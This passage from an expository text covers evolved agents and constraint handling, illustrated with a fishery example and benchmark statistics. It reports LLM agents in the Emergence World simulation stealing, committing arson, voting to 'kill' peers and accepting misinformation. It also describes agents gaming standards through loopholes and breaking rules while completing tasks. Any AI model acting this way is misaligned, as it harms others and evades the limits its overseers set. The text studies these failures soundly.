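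Selection can also stop improving both sides when one gets too far ahead. Suppose patrol vessels evolve alongside poachers and become good enough to catch every one. All poachers then score zero, so selection cannot favour the one that nearly escaped, and their rules drift at random. Selection stops improving the patrols too, because a careless patrol catches these poachers as easily as a careful one. The patrols may gradually lose their skill, and nobody will notice until they face a competent poacher from elsewhere.

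### When evolution misses the predicted equilibrium

Game theorists try to work out where such contests will end. Their best-known answer for evolving populations is the evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS. Once everyone uses it, no rare alternative can spread.

In *Genetic algorithms and non-ESS solutions to game theory models* (*Animal Behaviour*, 2007), Hamblin and Hurd tested this idea on a game in which two animals compete for a resource. Each animal is strong or weak and knows only its own strength. It sends one of two signals, sees the other's signal, and then attacks, pauses before attacking, or flees. A string of six letters encodes each of the 324 strategies. The game has one ESS, apart from a mirror image with the signals swapped. In it, the animals signal their strength honestly, and weak ones flee from strong ones.

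When all the opponents were fixed at the ESS, the genetic algorithm found the ESS in under 100 generations in every run. When the 100 members of the population played one another, only 11% of 1,500 runs reached it within 500 generations, although many of the runs started with some ESS players. In 73% of the runs, the population ended up attacking every time, whatever the signals.

Four strategies always attack, and they differ only in the signals they send. Since nobody responds to the signals, all four score the same and any of them can drift into a population of another, so none is an ESS. Hamblin and Hurd proved that the four together form an "evolutionarily stable set", which meets a wider definition of stability. Earlier mathematical studies of the game had overlooked this set. A few runs also ended on strategies that are not stable under either definition, and Hamblin and Hurd think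 evolution would have replaced these in longer runs.

The animals scored lower than they would have with honest signals. In one version of the game, the resource is worth 100 points, and an animal loses 15 points when it fights a weaker or equal opponent and 70 when it fights a stronger one. By Hamblin and Hurd's formulas, honest signallers average 42.5 points per encounter, while animals that always attack average 21.25. A designer who assumed that evolved agents would reach the ESS would have expected honest signals and usually got constant fighting. In *When will evolution lead to deceptive signaling in the Sir Philip Sidney game?*, Hamblin and Hurd (2009) found that evolution favoured a set of strategies without signalling in that game too.

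### Attackers and defenders

In *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics*, Hemberg, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared evolving one side with evolving both. They used a simulated computer network in which five agents defend against up to six attackers for 75 steps. The defenders start at zero and lose points whenever ordinary users cannot work, up to 10 at a time in critical zones. The attackers gain points from such failures. The agents' rules were tables of action probabilities in some experiments and short programs in others.

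Each evolving population had ten candidates, ran for at least 20 generations, and went through six trials. In the one-sided experiments, attackers or defenders evolved against a fixed opponent. In the two-sided experiments, every candidate played every candidate on the other side, for 100 pairings per generation.

Against the fixed attacker, even randomly generated populations of defenders contained a defender with a perfect score of zero. Testing against such a weak attacker therefore cannot separate good defenders from excellent ones. When both sides evolved, both scored lower than in the one-sided experiments, and their scores fluctuated. Although the algorithm always kept its best candidate, the best score could fall from one generation to the next because the opponents had changed.

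The coevolved teams faced opponents that were adapting to them, so this does not show that coevolution produced weaker teams. Hemberg and colleagues list the lack of tests against outside opponents as a limitation, and without such tests nobody can tell which method produced the better defenders.

### Telling progress from drift

An outside panel of opponents that never evolve and play no part in selection would help answer that question. Suppose the panel for the fishing fleet consists of one searcher, one follower and one decoy. Every generation in the cycle then gets one win, one draw and one loss, which shows that the fleet isn't improving. The panel has to be varied, since a panel of only searchers would give followers a perfect score and decoys zero. *The Exploitation of Cooperation in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a test of this kind, in which strategies evolve against one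 another, as in Axelrod's ten runs, and then face a wide variety of other opponents.

Another measurement tests new boats against an archive of past champions. If a new boat beats the latest champion but loses to an earlier one, the fleet may be going in circles. Selection can also use the archive. Once the archive holds a searcher, a follower and a decoy, none of the three rules has an advantage against it, so selection no longer rewards the next step in the cycle. But if the archive is used in selection, results against it are no longer a held-out test.

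The most detailed check is a table of every generation against every other. For the cycling fleet, with 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, it looks like this:

| | Against gen. 1 | Against gen. 2 | Against gen. 3 | Against gen. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen. 1 (searchers) | ½ | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Gen. 2 (followers) | 1 | ½ | 0 | 1 |
| Gen. 3 (decoys) | 0 | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Gen. 4 (searchers) | ½ | 0 | 1 | ½ |

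If progress were steady, each generation would beat all earlier ones, and every entry below the diagonal would be 1. Here generation 4 beats generation 3, loses to generation 2 and draws with generation 1. A full table takes a lot of computation, because 100 generations make 4,950 pairs, or 99,000 games at 20 games per pair. Sampling every tenth generation reduces this to 45 pairs and 900 games, but can miss a short cycle. The table also cannot show a weakness that all the generations share, which is another reason to use an outside panel.

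Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Evaluation*, used both an archive and a panel. Their system, Famou, evolves programs of 500 to 1,700 lines that play a maritime version of capture the flag, with three boats on each side. A language model rewrites the programs, starting from four handwritten strategies. The system adds each new champion to the opponents that later candidates must face. It also gives extra weight to the opponent the champion does worst against.

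Candidates first play three games against each opponent, and promising ones then play 20. The longer tests were necessary because three-game scores barely correlated (0.11) with scores from 20 to 40 games.

Li and colleagues compared Famou with two systems that do not add champions to the opponents, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. Each ran three times for 400 rounds. The final programs played ten opponents, five from the original training set and five that had played no part in selection. With the better of two language models, the average win rates were:

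| System | Five training opponents | Five unseen opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Famou | 74% | 62% |
| ShinkaEvolve | 78% | 34% |
| OpenEvolve | 69% | 31% |

ShinkaEvolve does best against the training opponents but loses most of its games against the unseen ones. Its programs had over-specialised, like the 11 populations in Axelrod's experiment, and this showed only in the games against the unseen half of the panel. The comparison fixed the number of rounds but not the computing time, and Famou used more time than the others.

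The evidence that the archive itself made the difference is weaker. In single runs with the other language model, Li and colleagues removed one feature at a time. Without past champions, a score combining wins and winning margins fell from 0.521 to 0.450, but a difference that large could easily be chance (p = 0.084). Without the 20-game tests, it fell to 0.385 (p = 0.002). Removing all three special features produced a smaller drop, to 0.432, than removing the 20-game tests alone, so the features' effects are not additive.

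Li and colleagues also had the systems' best programs play each other. With the better language model, OpenEvolve's programs beat ShinkaEvolve's in direct games, although ShinkaEvolve's had done better against the panel. Average scores against a panel can therefore be a poor guide to which of two programs will win when they play each other.

### Good conduct in mixed company

How an agent behaves can also depend on the agents around it. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, describe simulated towns built by their company, Emergence AI. Each town had ten agents controlled by language models and ran for up to 15 days. Four of the towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. The agents had the same roles and tools in every town, and the same rules against theft, violence, arson and deception. They could die by running out of energy or by a vote of the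 other agents.

These agents adapt through memory. Each has a record of past events, a diary that it writes and rereads, and notes on its relationships with the others, all of which can influence what it does next. No algorithm copies, mutates or selects the agents, as a genetic algorithm would, and the underlying models stay the same.

Akkil and colleagues counted punches, thefts and arson as crimes. The town run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 had none, and all its agents survived. *Grok-powered AI society collapsed in 4 days in experiment by Emergence AI* (Donmez, 2026) gives the totals for the other single-model towns. Gemini 3 Flash agents committed 683 crimes in 15 days, and Grok 4.1 Fast agents committed 183 in about four days, by which time they were all dead. GPT-5-mini agents committed only two, but died within a week because they didn't do what they needed to do to survive.

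The totals make Gemini look almost four times as bad as Grok, but Gemini's agents also lived almost four times as long. Dividing by ten agents and by the number of days gives about 4.6 crimes per agent per day in both towns. (Grok's true rate must be somewhat higher, since some of its agents probably died before the fourth day.)

In the mixed town, the crime count rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have begun to restrain themselves. The blog alphai.cz (2026) points to a simpler explanation, that the count stopped at 352 when seven of the ten agents died.

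According to Verdict, Emergence reported that Claude agents in this town committed theft and intimidation, although they had followed the rules in their own town. They may have copied their neighbours, retaliated against them, or stolen because they were short of energy. To separate these causes, a researcher could place Claude agents among scripted neighbours who break the rules but never attack them, and vary how much energy is available. Whatever the cause, the agents' behaviour among other Claude agents did not predict their behaviour in a mixed town, so agents would also need to be tested among the kinds of agents they will meet in use.

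The evidence is limited. Akkil and colleagues ran each type of town several times and say the broad outcome was consistent, but their published figures come from one run of each. With ten agents divided among four models, there were also few Claude agents to observe.

Emergence has a commercial interest in the subject. It helps small businesses build applications with AI (Barkley, 2026, *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*), and it argues that future autonomous systems need formally verified safety architectures. It has released its prompts, logs and settings, so others can check the May results. In September it announced a second experiment, with seven towns over 16 days, in which the researchers introduced phishing attacks and misinformation. Barkley reports that agents accepted false information from other agents without checking it, and voted to "kill"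 one of the agents.

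## Can limits on behaviour be built into the evolution?

The agents in Emergence AI's simulated towns had a rule against theft, but the program still let them steal. A designer who evolves agents can go beyond stating a rule by changing which candidates the algorithm copies or which ones it can create, which researchers call constraint handling. The techniques differ in what they guarantee, and most work only if somebody notices the violation.

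### Rejecting and penalising

The "death penalty" discards every candidate that violates a limit, so no known violator can become a parent. New violators will still appear, because two compliant parents can produce a child that violates the limit, as happened with the first reef rule. Discarding violators can also slow the search. A boat can follow the fish from the deep water to the bank by two routes, and discarding reef rules closes the one through the reef.

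*Tackling Unit Commitment and Load Dispatch Problems Considering All Constraints* (2019) treats the death penalty as the extreme case of a broader approach, which lowers a violator's score instead of removing it:

score = catch − R × number of violations

Violators then survive alongside rule-keepers for a while but eventually lose out. Some versions keep the penalty R low at first and raise it later, so that the early search can pass through forbidden solutions. Choosing R is often difficult, according to *Feasibility Preserving Constraint-Handling Strategies for Real Parameter Evolutionary Optimization* (2015), because R must be proportionate to both the score and the size of the violation.

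In the fishery, suppose that all the boats follow 01100, which means spending the day's four hauls at the bank. In the early seasons, this yields 8 tonnes a day. A boat whose first digit flips spends the day on the closed reef and lands 16 tonnes, 8 more than at the bank. A penalty of 10 deters this, because it reduces the poacher's score to 6. But if the patrol detects only half of the days on the reef, the expected penalty is 5 and the poacher averages 11, which is again more than the 8 from the bank. To deter poaching, the penalty must exceed the gain divided by the chance of detection, which is 8/0.5 = 16.

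Even a penalty above 16 can fail, depending on how the algorithm picks parents. In roulette-wheel selection, a boat's chance of being picked is proportional to its score and can't fall below zero, so a caught poacher loses at most its 16 tonnes. If poachers are caught on half the days, they average (16 + 0)/2 = 8 tonnes, the same as the legal boats, however large the penalty is. Scoring each boat over many days solves this.

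Truncation selection is worse at limiting poaching. Suppose that only the top quarter of the fleet breeds and each parent leaves four copies. While poachers are rare, those that escape detection are always in the top quarter. Half of the poachers escape and leave four copies each, and the other half leave none, so their number doubles on average each generation, whatever the size of the penalty. To stop them from spreading, the patrol would have to detect poaching on more than three quarters of the days it occurs.

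### Putting compliance first

Deb's feasibility rules avoid the need to choose R. The algorithm compares candidates in pairs, and a rule-keeper always beats a violator. Between two rule-keepers, the one with the better score wins, and between two violators, the one with the smaller violation wins. A boat that lands 2 tonnes inshore therefore beats one that lands 28 on the reef, and no catch can make up for a detected violation. According to *A Review on Constraint Handling Techniques for Population-based Algorithms* (2022), the disadvantage is that the population may settle too early on a poor solution because it is legal.

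Softer versions let some violators survive. The ε-constrained method ignores any violation up to a limit ε. If ε is one haul, a boat that makes a single haul on the reef counts as legal. Stochastic ranking sorts the population by comparing neighbours in the list. With a set probability, it compares them by score alone, even if one is a violator.

*A Comparison of Constraint Handling Techniques for Dynamic Constrained Optimization Problems* (Ameca-Alducin, Hasani-Shoreh and colleagues, 2018) tested these three techniques and a simple penalty on 14 changing problems. Feasibility rules and the ε-constrained method had the lowest modified offline error, a measure that counts heavily against a technique when its best candidate is forbidden. On one problem their errors were about 0.10, compared with 0.12 for stochastic ranking and 1.14 for the penalty. But stochastic ranking needed the fewest evaluations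 to find an optimum, and the penalty found one most often. The strict feasibility rules did about as well as the more lenient ε-constrained method, even though one might expect a few forbidden solutions to be useful when the limits move, since they may become legal.

A designer can also make compliance a second objective, as *Adaptation and Self-Organization in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2009) mentions. In a common version, the algorithm keeps every candidate that no other candidate beats on both objectives. In the early seasons, 10111 lands 21 tonnes with no reef hauls, 11110 lands 24 with six, and 11111 lands 28 with seven, so all three survive. A boat that lands 20 tonnes with five reef hauls does not, because 10111 does better on both. The designer can see from the survivors that the closure reduces each boat's catch by up to 7 tonnes. But this method doesn't guarantee compliance, because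 the most successful poacher always survives. Somebody has to choose a legal rule before use, and in a system that is still adapting, nobody makes that choice before the poacher sails.

### Making a violation impossible to write

Repair turns a forbidden candidate into a permitted one before anyone uses it. The fishery program could replace area code 11, the reef, with 10, the deep water. No boat would then fish on the reef, and no patrol would be needed, because the program checks the string instead of watching the boat. Repair is this easy only when somebody knows how to fix the fault. *Adaptation and Self-Organization in Evolutionary Algorithms* warns that repair can be as hard as solving the original problem.

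The choice of repair also affects what evolves. *Feasibility Preserving Constraint-Handling Strategies for Real Parameter Evolutionary Optimization* cites studies in which repair biased the search and hindered exploration. Suppose again that the fleet is in the deep water when the fish move to the bank. If repair turns 11 into 10, a boat whose second digit flips goes back to the deep water. If repair turns 11 into 01, the same flip takes the boat to the bank, and the average wait for the first boat to arrive falls from about 500 generations to about five. Returning to the deep water would still take two flips.

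A grammar prevents the program from producing a forbidden rule. Samarasinghe, Lakshika and colleagues used one in *Automatic Synthesis of Swarm Behavioural Rules from their Atomic Components* to evolve rules for simulated flocking birds. Their grammar lists the conditions a bird may check (such as its distance from the centre of the flock), seven movements it may make, and the ways of combining them. The genetic algorithm works on a binary string, which the program turns into numbers to choose among the grammar's options.

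A fishery grammar might offer three areas: inshore, bank and deep water. To choose one, the program reads the next number in the string, divides it by the number of options and takes the remainder. If the number is 7, dividing by 3 leaves 1, and counting from zero, option 1 is the bank. Every number leads to an open area, so no mutation or crossover can produce a trip to the reef.

The grammar can also help meet the standard for the fish stock. If it allows at most three hauls per boat each season, the fleet can take no more than 20 × 3 × 3 = 180 tonnes a season from the open areas, less than the 200 that regrow in an average season. But a series of bad seasons could still cause a collapse. The limit would also reduce the catch of a boat that used to land 21 tonnes to 9.

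Samarasinghe and colleagues wanted to reduce human design work, and safety was not their aim. They found that the grammar produced rules that people could extract and reuse, which ordinary genetic programming did not. Such rules should also be easier to inspect. Types can also restrict programs. A type is a label, such as "distance" or "number of hauls", that determines where a value may appear. *Data types as a more ergonomic frontend for Grammar-Guided Genetic Programming* (2022) describes systems that use types to create only valid programs.

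This kind of guarantee limits which acts an agent can perform, but many standards concern the consequences of those acts. The flocking grammar includes "move forward" and "turn by an angle". Boats that steered by those two instructions could reach the reef without using a forbidden instruction. To prevent this, the designer would have to add a position check before every move, and the guarantee would then be only as reliable as the boat's navigation.

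### A safe result or a safe search

Except with repair and grammars, the designer usually finds out that a candidate violates a limit by trying it. In a simulation, this uses only computing time. If the rules evolve on working boats, each trial is a real trip to the reef, so the designer may need the search itself to be safe as well as the rules it produces.

*Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) describes a method in which an evolutionary algorithm searches for small neural networks that control robots and satisfy hard limits in a fixed set of scenarios. The program then tests a successful network on scenarios drawn at random from the full range of conditions. If the network fails any of them, the program adds those scenarios to the set and restarts the search. The method aims to make the final network safe, but candidates can fail many times during the search.

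When trials can do harm, the designer needs to limit the harmful ones. Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2021), in *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques*, separate feasibility constraints, which a candidate can break without serious consequences, from safety constraints, where a violation may wreck a machine or injure a person. A safe search limits the number of unsafe trials, often to zero. Kim and colleagues suggest that researchers had rarely used evolutionary algorithms for such problems because mutation and crossover produce novel candidates, and a basic algorithm does not estimate a candidate's safety before trying it.

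The following year, *Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2022) compared two evolutionary algorithms with four methods based on Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts the score of an untried candidate and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. One evolutionary algorithm ignored safety, and the other used violation avoidance, which rejects a new candidate if the most similar one already tried was unsafe.

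Two of the Gaussian-process methods, SafeOpt and Safe-UCB, need a limit L on how fast the safety value can change. They treat a new candidate x as safe if some candidate s, already considered safe, satisfies

(cautious estimate of the safety value of s) − L × (distance from s to x) ≥ h

where h is the lowest safe value. Suppose that the fleet's current rules will leave at least 400 tonnes of fish at the end of the season, well above the collapse level of 100. One more haul per boat removes at most 20 × 3 = 60 tonnes from the open areas. Up to (400 − 100)/60 = 5 extra hauls per boat are therefore safe for that season. Modified versions of both methods do without L and rely on the model's predictions.

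Kim and colleagues used two artificial problems, one with a single peak and one with four, and counted any score below a threshold as unsafe. Each run allowed 100 trials and started from either two or ten safe candidates. On the single-peaked problem, starting with ten generally sped up progress. But the evolutionary algorithms made more unsafe trials, because their populations were larger and explored more.

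On the four-peaked problem, a high threshold turned the safe area around each peak into an island. When the starting candidates were on two of these islands, the evolutionary algorithms found better solutions than the Gaussian-process methods but made more unsafe trials than most of those methods. When all the starting candidates were on a third island, no method found the highest peak.

The results changed when Kim and colleagues ended each run at the first unsafe trial. On the four-peaked problem, violation avoidance failed early and did very badly, while the modified versions of SafeOpt and Safe-UCB did best. On the single-peaked problem, only the original versions of SafeOpt and Safe-UCB, which had L as extra information, converged efficiently. Kim and colleagues concluded that evolutionary algorithms are not safe optimisers in general, but could be made safe by adding a check before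 each trial.

### Later safe searches

*CMA-ES for Safe Optimization* (Uchida, Hamano and colleagues, 2024) adds a stronger check. CMA-ES is an evolutionary algorithm that draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and shifts it towards the better ones. The safe version estimates L from earlier trials, uses it to calculate a safe region around the candidates that proved safe, and moves each new candidate to the nearest point in that region.

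In one test, safety required one variable to stay at or below zero. Over 50 runs, the safe version made a median of zero unsafe trials on every problem, while the comparison methods kept making unsafe trials. The safe version was often slower, and on one problem it needed almost twice as many trials. With a different safety limit, it made some unsafe trials early in searches with 20 variables, probably because it had too little data to estimate L. Violation avoidance again made more unsafe trials, and a version of SafeOpt designed for larger problems made little progress on two test functions.

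Uchida, Hamano and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Stochastic Natural Gradient Method for Safe Optimization on Binary Space*, applied the same idea to strings of binary digits, the form the boats' rules take. The distance between two strings is the number of digits that differ. If a tested string is 6 units inside the safety limit and one flip can change the safety value by at most 2, strings up to three flips away count as safe. In their experiments, this method suppressed unsafe trials effectively, unlike the methods they compared it with.

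L is still an estimate. If it is so high that the safe region contains no untried strings, the program lowers it until the region includes the neighbours of at least one tested string. This keeps the search going at some risk, so "safe" here means that unsafe trials are rare but still possible.

Both methods assume that the safety value can be measured without noise, and they work best when it changes gradually. The number of hauls on the reef changes abruptly. A boat following rule 10111 makes none and a boat following the neighbouring rule 11111 makes seven, so the second boat's hauls could not be predicted from the first boat's record.

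### Norms and moral sense

Limits can also come from outside the agent, as laws do. A norm is a rule about what agents may or must do. In *Offline Evolution of Normative Systems*, Hjelmblom used a genetic algorithm to help design a set of norms before the agents start work. In the fishery, each string could encode the closed areas and the size of the fine instead of a boat's rule. Its score would depend on how the fleet behaved under those norms.

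Montes and Sierra, in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, choose norms by how well their consequences match stated values. They measure each norm's contribution by its Shapley value, the average improvement from adding it across every order in which the norms could be introduced. Suppose that fines alone and patrols alone prevent no poaching trips, but together they prevent 60. Whichever is introduced second is credited with all 60, so each has a Shapley value of 30. A ministry that tested fines alone would wrongly conclude that they were useless.

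Spronck and Berendsen (2009), in *Evolutionary Ethics in Agent Societies*, studied whether agents would evolve a moral sense without a rule-maker. Their agents lived on a grid, and each had five to seven rules for when to wander, forage, steal or share. Agents had to be healthy to mate, and children inherited a mixture of their parents' rules. Spronck and Berendsen recorded the adults' actions late in each run and averaged them over 20 runs:

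| Society | Stealing | Sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 46% | 0.2% |
| Agents remember how others treated them | 37% | 0.4% |
| Public reputation | 35% | 0.2% |
| One gift earns a good reputation for life | 38% | 3.7% |
| One theft earns a bad reputation for life | 20% | 0.2% |

The basic society was stable even though nearly half of its members' actions were thefts. Selection favoured behaviour that kept agents fed, and the population could survive a lot of theft. Giving thieves a permanent bad reputation more than halved the thefts, but partly because agents evolved rules for punishing known thieves by stealing from them. A standard that forbade all theft would count those punishments as violations. The model also recorded every theft correctly, which few real communities can do.

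In another version, children could not survive without help from their parents, and Spronck and Berendsen removed stealing from the available actions. Only 20 of 2,000 societies survived, and in those sharing rose to 16%. The ban on theft held because the agents had no way to steal, as with a grammar, but sharing still had to evolve, and in the other societies it did not evolve in time to save them.

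### When a new rule changes the behaviour

A limit that works on today's agents may fail once they adapt to it. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas. People's decisions depend on the policy in force, so a model based on their behaviour under an old policy may not predict their behaviour under a new one.

The penalty for poaching has this weakness. Suppose a ministry finds that its patrol detects 50 of every 100 trips to the reef, and sets the penalty at 20. The expected penalty is 10, more than the gain of 8, so poaching should stop. But the 50% is an average over two routes. Half of the trips approach from the north, where the patrol detects 70%, and half from the south, where it detects 30%. The expected penalty is 14 in the north and only 6 in the south, so poaching from the south is still worthwhile, and selection shifts the poachers there. If they still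 make 100 trips, the patrol now detects 30, so recorded violations fall by 40% even though the amount of poaching is unchanged. To deter the southern trips, the penalty would have to exceed 8/0.3, or about 27.

*ADAGE* (Evans, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework in which the rule-maker adapts along with the agents. In the outer layer, the rule-maker, called the leader, sets some feature of the environment, such as a tax rate. In the inner layer, the agents observe this setting and act to increase their own rewards. The leader looks for the setting that gives it the highest reward after the agents have responded as well as they can. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game. The two layers take turns improving, mostly through reinforcement learning rather than a genetic algorithm. Because the agents' rules take the leader's setting as an input, the agents can respond to a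 new tax rate without retraining.

In one experiment, a simulated government set taxes on income and assets while households chose how much to work and save. The government's reward, which was the sum of the households' rewards, rose well above its level without taxes, and wealth became more equal. Households also worked and saved less, which a model with fixed behaviour would not have shown.

In another experiment, the leader taxed traders who switched between entering a market and staying out, to reduce fluctuations in the number who entered. Evans and colleagues tested the tax at nine market capacities, and the standard deviation fell at seven of them and the average percentage change at six. With room for ten traders, the tax reduced fluctuations by only one of these measures, as the standard deviation fell from 3.67 to 1.49 but the average percentage change rose from 0.08 to 0.13.

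Evans and colleagues approximate the agents' best responses and do not guarantee that the two layers reach an equilibrium. The leader's reward, like any score, can also be exploited. A market that no agent ever enters has no fluctuations, so it would earn the leader a perfect score.

The framework answers the Lucas critique only if the simulated agents respond as real ones would. Evans and colleagues also used the framework to adjust agents in a cobweb market, the kind Arifovic studied, to match prices from experiments with people. The average error was 0.005, compared with 0.013 for fully rational agents. A ministry would need similar evidence about how skippers respond to fines.

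### Violations that nobody has named

Each of these methods restrains only behaviour that somebody has named and that a program or a patrol can detect. Repair and grammars make detection easier, because a program can read a boat's rule before the boat sails, but somebody must still name the behaviour to be prevented. Suppose that fish regularly swim out over the edge of the reef, and the fleet evolves to wait for them just outside the boundary. The grammar contains no trip to the reef and the position logs show no violations, but the boats may still empty the area that the closure was meant to protect.

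## Which measurements would show that behaviour is appropriate as well as successful?

The boats that wait just outside the reef have a clean record, because the closed-area standard counts only hauls inside the boundary. How well behaved a fleet looks depends on what somebody has chosen to count. Turning a standard into a measurement takes five choices, shown here for the fishery's two standards:

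| Choice | Closed-area standard | Stock standard |
|---|---|---|
| Event (what counts as a violation) | a haul inside the boundary | a run in which the stock falls below 100 tonnes |
| Exposure (the opportunities to set the count against) | hauls made within reach of the reef | complete runs |
| Severity | tonnes taken from the reef | tonnes below 100, added up over the seasons |
| Margin (how far the agents stayed from the limit) | distance from the boundary to the nearest haul outside it | lowest stock in the run, minus 100 |
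| Effect on others | fish lost to boats that stayed out | catch lost by everyone who uses the same stock |

### From a standard to a number

A boat that follows rule 11111 makes seven hauls on the reef in a season. The standard applies to every haul, so these count as seven violations rather than as one offending boat.

An event can also be a failure to act. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as co-pilots in simulated light-aircraft emergencies. Some of its 259 safety rules forbid an action outright, some forbid it only in certain conditions, and some require the model to do something within its first few actions. Undoing a forbidden action later does not erase the violation. By the same reasoning, a skipper's haul of reef fish still counts even if the skipper throws the fish back.

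Accounting for how often each fleet has the opportunity to poach can reverse a comparison between them. Suppose a northern fleet makes 12 reef hauls in a season and a southern fleet makes 6. The north makes 600 hauls in all and the south 100, so the rates per haul are 2% and 6%, and the south looks worse. But most northern boats never go near the reef. Only 40 of the north's hauls take place within reach of it, compared with all 100 of the south's, so the north poaches on 30% of its opportunities and the south on 6%. The rate per haul describes the fleets where they fish now, but the rate per opportunity is a better guide to what would happen if the fish moved towards the reef.

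*ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) gives AI agents 375 office tasks in a web browser, with 3,057 rules attached. It uses a simpler denominator, dividing the violations of each kind of rule by the number of rules of that kind. This makes categories of different sizes comparable, but it does not count opportunities to break the rules. For example, an agent that never reaches a page from which it could enter a forbidden area will appear to respect the rule against entering it.

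Severity matters because a simple count treats small and large violations alike. If the minimum fish stock is 100 tonnes, one run may dip to 95 tonnes for a single season while another stays at 5 tonnes for six seasons, and both count as one collapse. Adding up the shortfalls for each season gives 5 for the first run and 6 × 95 = 570 for the second. But many small shortfalls can add up to the same total as one large one, so it helps to report the worst single violation as well.

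If the minimum allowed stock is 100 tonnes, a run whose lowest stock was 105 tonnes and one whose lowest was 400 both comply, but their margins are 5 and 300 tonnes. Every run has a margin, so margins are informative even in a small batch, where a collapse that happens once in 100 runs will usually not appear. If the typical margin shrinks from one generation to the next, the designer can act before the first collapse.

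A modeller can measure a boat's effect on others by running the simulation with the boat's rule and again with a harmless substitute, then comparing what everyone else catches. When one of the twenty boats that share the bank's 60 tonnes switches from three hauls to seven, it gains 3.56 tonnes. The other nineteen drop from 3 tonnes to 2.81 each, together losing what the first boat gained. No standard forbids this, and the boat's own score improves. For the boats at the reef's edge, the modeller can compare the stock inside the reef with and without them, which position logs don't record.

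### Success and compliance in the same runs

Suppose that a fleet reaches its catch target in 60% of runs and keeps to both standards in 60%. It may do both in far fewer. In 100 runs, the 60 successful ones and the 60 compliant ones add up to 120, so at least 20 runs must be both, and at most 60 can be. In general, if S is the share of successful runs and C the share of compliant ones, then

S + C − 1 ≤ share that does both ≤ the smaller of S and C

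(with a minimum of zero if S + C is less than 1).

At 20%, the fleet breaks a standard in 40 of its 60 successful runs, and in another 40 runs it behaves well but catches too little. At 60%, it breaks no standard in any successful run. A designer who tests the catch in one set of runs and the conduct in another cannot tell these cases apart. The fishery could plausibly be at the low end, because a haul on the reef adds more to the catch than a haul anywhere else.

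Tests of language-model agents show how much the overlap between successful and appropriate behaviour can vary. These agents did not evolve, but the same counts can be made for agents that did. Levy and colleagues tested three agents, which completed 24.3% of their tasks on average but only 15.0% without breaking a rule, so 38% of the apparent successes involved a violation. The agents completed 18.2% of tasks without a violation when one rule was in force, and 7.1% when there were five or more.

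Yuan and colleagues found almost the opposite. They ran twelve models three times each on 73 emergencies, which gave 2,628 episodes:

| | Complied | Broke a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 1,024 | 20 |
| Did not complete it | 1,308 | 276 |

The models completed 40% of the episodes and complied in 89%. Those totals are consistent with anywhere from 28% to 40% of episodes being both completed and compliant. The actual share was 39%, because only 2% of the completed episodes involved a violation, compared with 17% of the incomplete ones.

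A compliance rate alone can also hide a lot of unfinished work. A fleet that never leaves port, for example, would have perfect compliance because it would break neither standard. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tests agents on software for managing customer records, and 165 of its tasks include explicit prohibitions. On average, the agents respected all the prohibitions in 91.2% of these tasks but met the full requirements in only 66.8%, so in 24.4% they broke no prohibition and still failed.

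### What each summary hides

A ministry choosing between fleets will probably want a single number, such as a weighted sum that subtracts a penalty for each violation from the catch. Suppose Fleet A lands 150 tonnes a season with no reef hauls, and Fleet B lands 190 tonnes with four. If the penalty is 5 tonnes per reef haul, Fleet B scores higher, by 170 to 150. If it is 15 tonnes, Fleet A scores higher, by 150 to 130. The score also doesn't show how a fleet reached it. With a 5-tonne penalty, a fleet could score 150 by landing 150 tonnes with no reef hauls or 230 tonnes with 16. Nor can a weighted sum express a standard that allows no violations, because a large enough catch will always offset the penalties.

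Another option is to set a limit on violations and rank the fleets within it by catch. This suits the stock standard, which allows a collapse in 1 run in 100. But it treats all fleets within the limit as equally well behaved, and it rejects a fleet with two collapses in 100 runs and one with fifty alike. A limit on the average can also hide how violations are distributed. One reef haul in every run and 100 in a single run out of 100 both average one per run. If selection uses the same limit, the fleet will tend to use its whole allowance whenever violations raise the catch.

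Levy and colleagues count a task only if the agent completes it without a violation. This penalises both recklessness and excessive caution, as intended, but gives both the same score of zero. Yuan and colleagues use a similar score. On their test, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 59.4% and Qwen3.7-Max 58.9%, but Gemini broke a rule in 1 of its 219 episodes and Qwen in 21.

A two-way table like the one above separates those failures, but it omits severity, margin and partial success. In 1,068 of Yuan and colleagues' failed episodes, the model had achieved every critical goal and missed only some of the others. The table also doesn't always identify the better fleet, since one fleet may have both more clean successes and more violations. It is still the best starting point, because a reader can work out both rates and their overlap from it. The worst violation and the smallest margin should appear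 beside it.

### The Price equation as a warning sign

All these figures describe how agents behave now. In an evolving population, it also matters which agents are leaving copies. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection, connects the two:

change in the mean of z = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is any measurable trait, such as a boat's number of violations. Relative fitness, w, is the number of copies a boat leaves divided by the average number, so w always averages 1. Δz is the difference in z between a boat's offspring and the boat itself. Cov(w, z) is the effect of selection, and is positive when boats with more violations tend to leave more copies. The other term is the average effect of mutation and crossover, with each boat weighted by the copies it leaves.

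Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives it in a few lines. If a type makes up a share q of the population before selection, it makes up q′ = wq afterwards. The change in the mean is then

Σq′z′ − Σqz = Σ(q′ − q)z + Σq′(z′ − z)

The first sum on the right equals the covariance, and the second equals the mutation term. As Frank points out, this is only a way of writing down a change, with no assumptions about its cause.

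Four boats are enough for an example:

| Boat | Violations (z) | Copies (w) | w × z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 8 |
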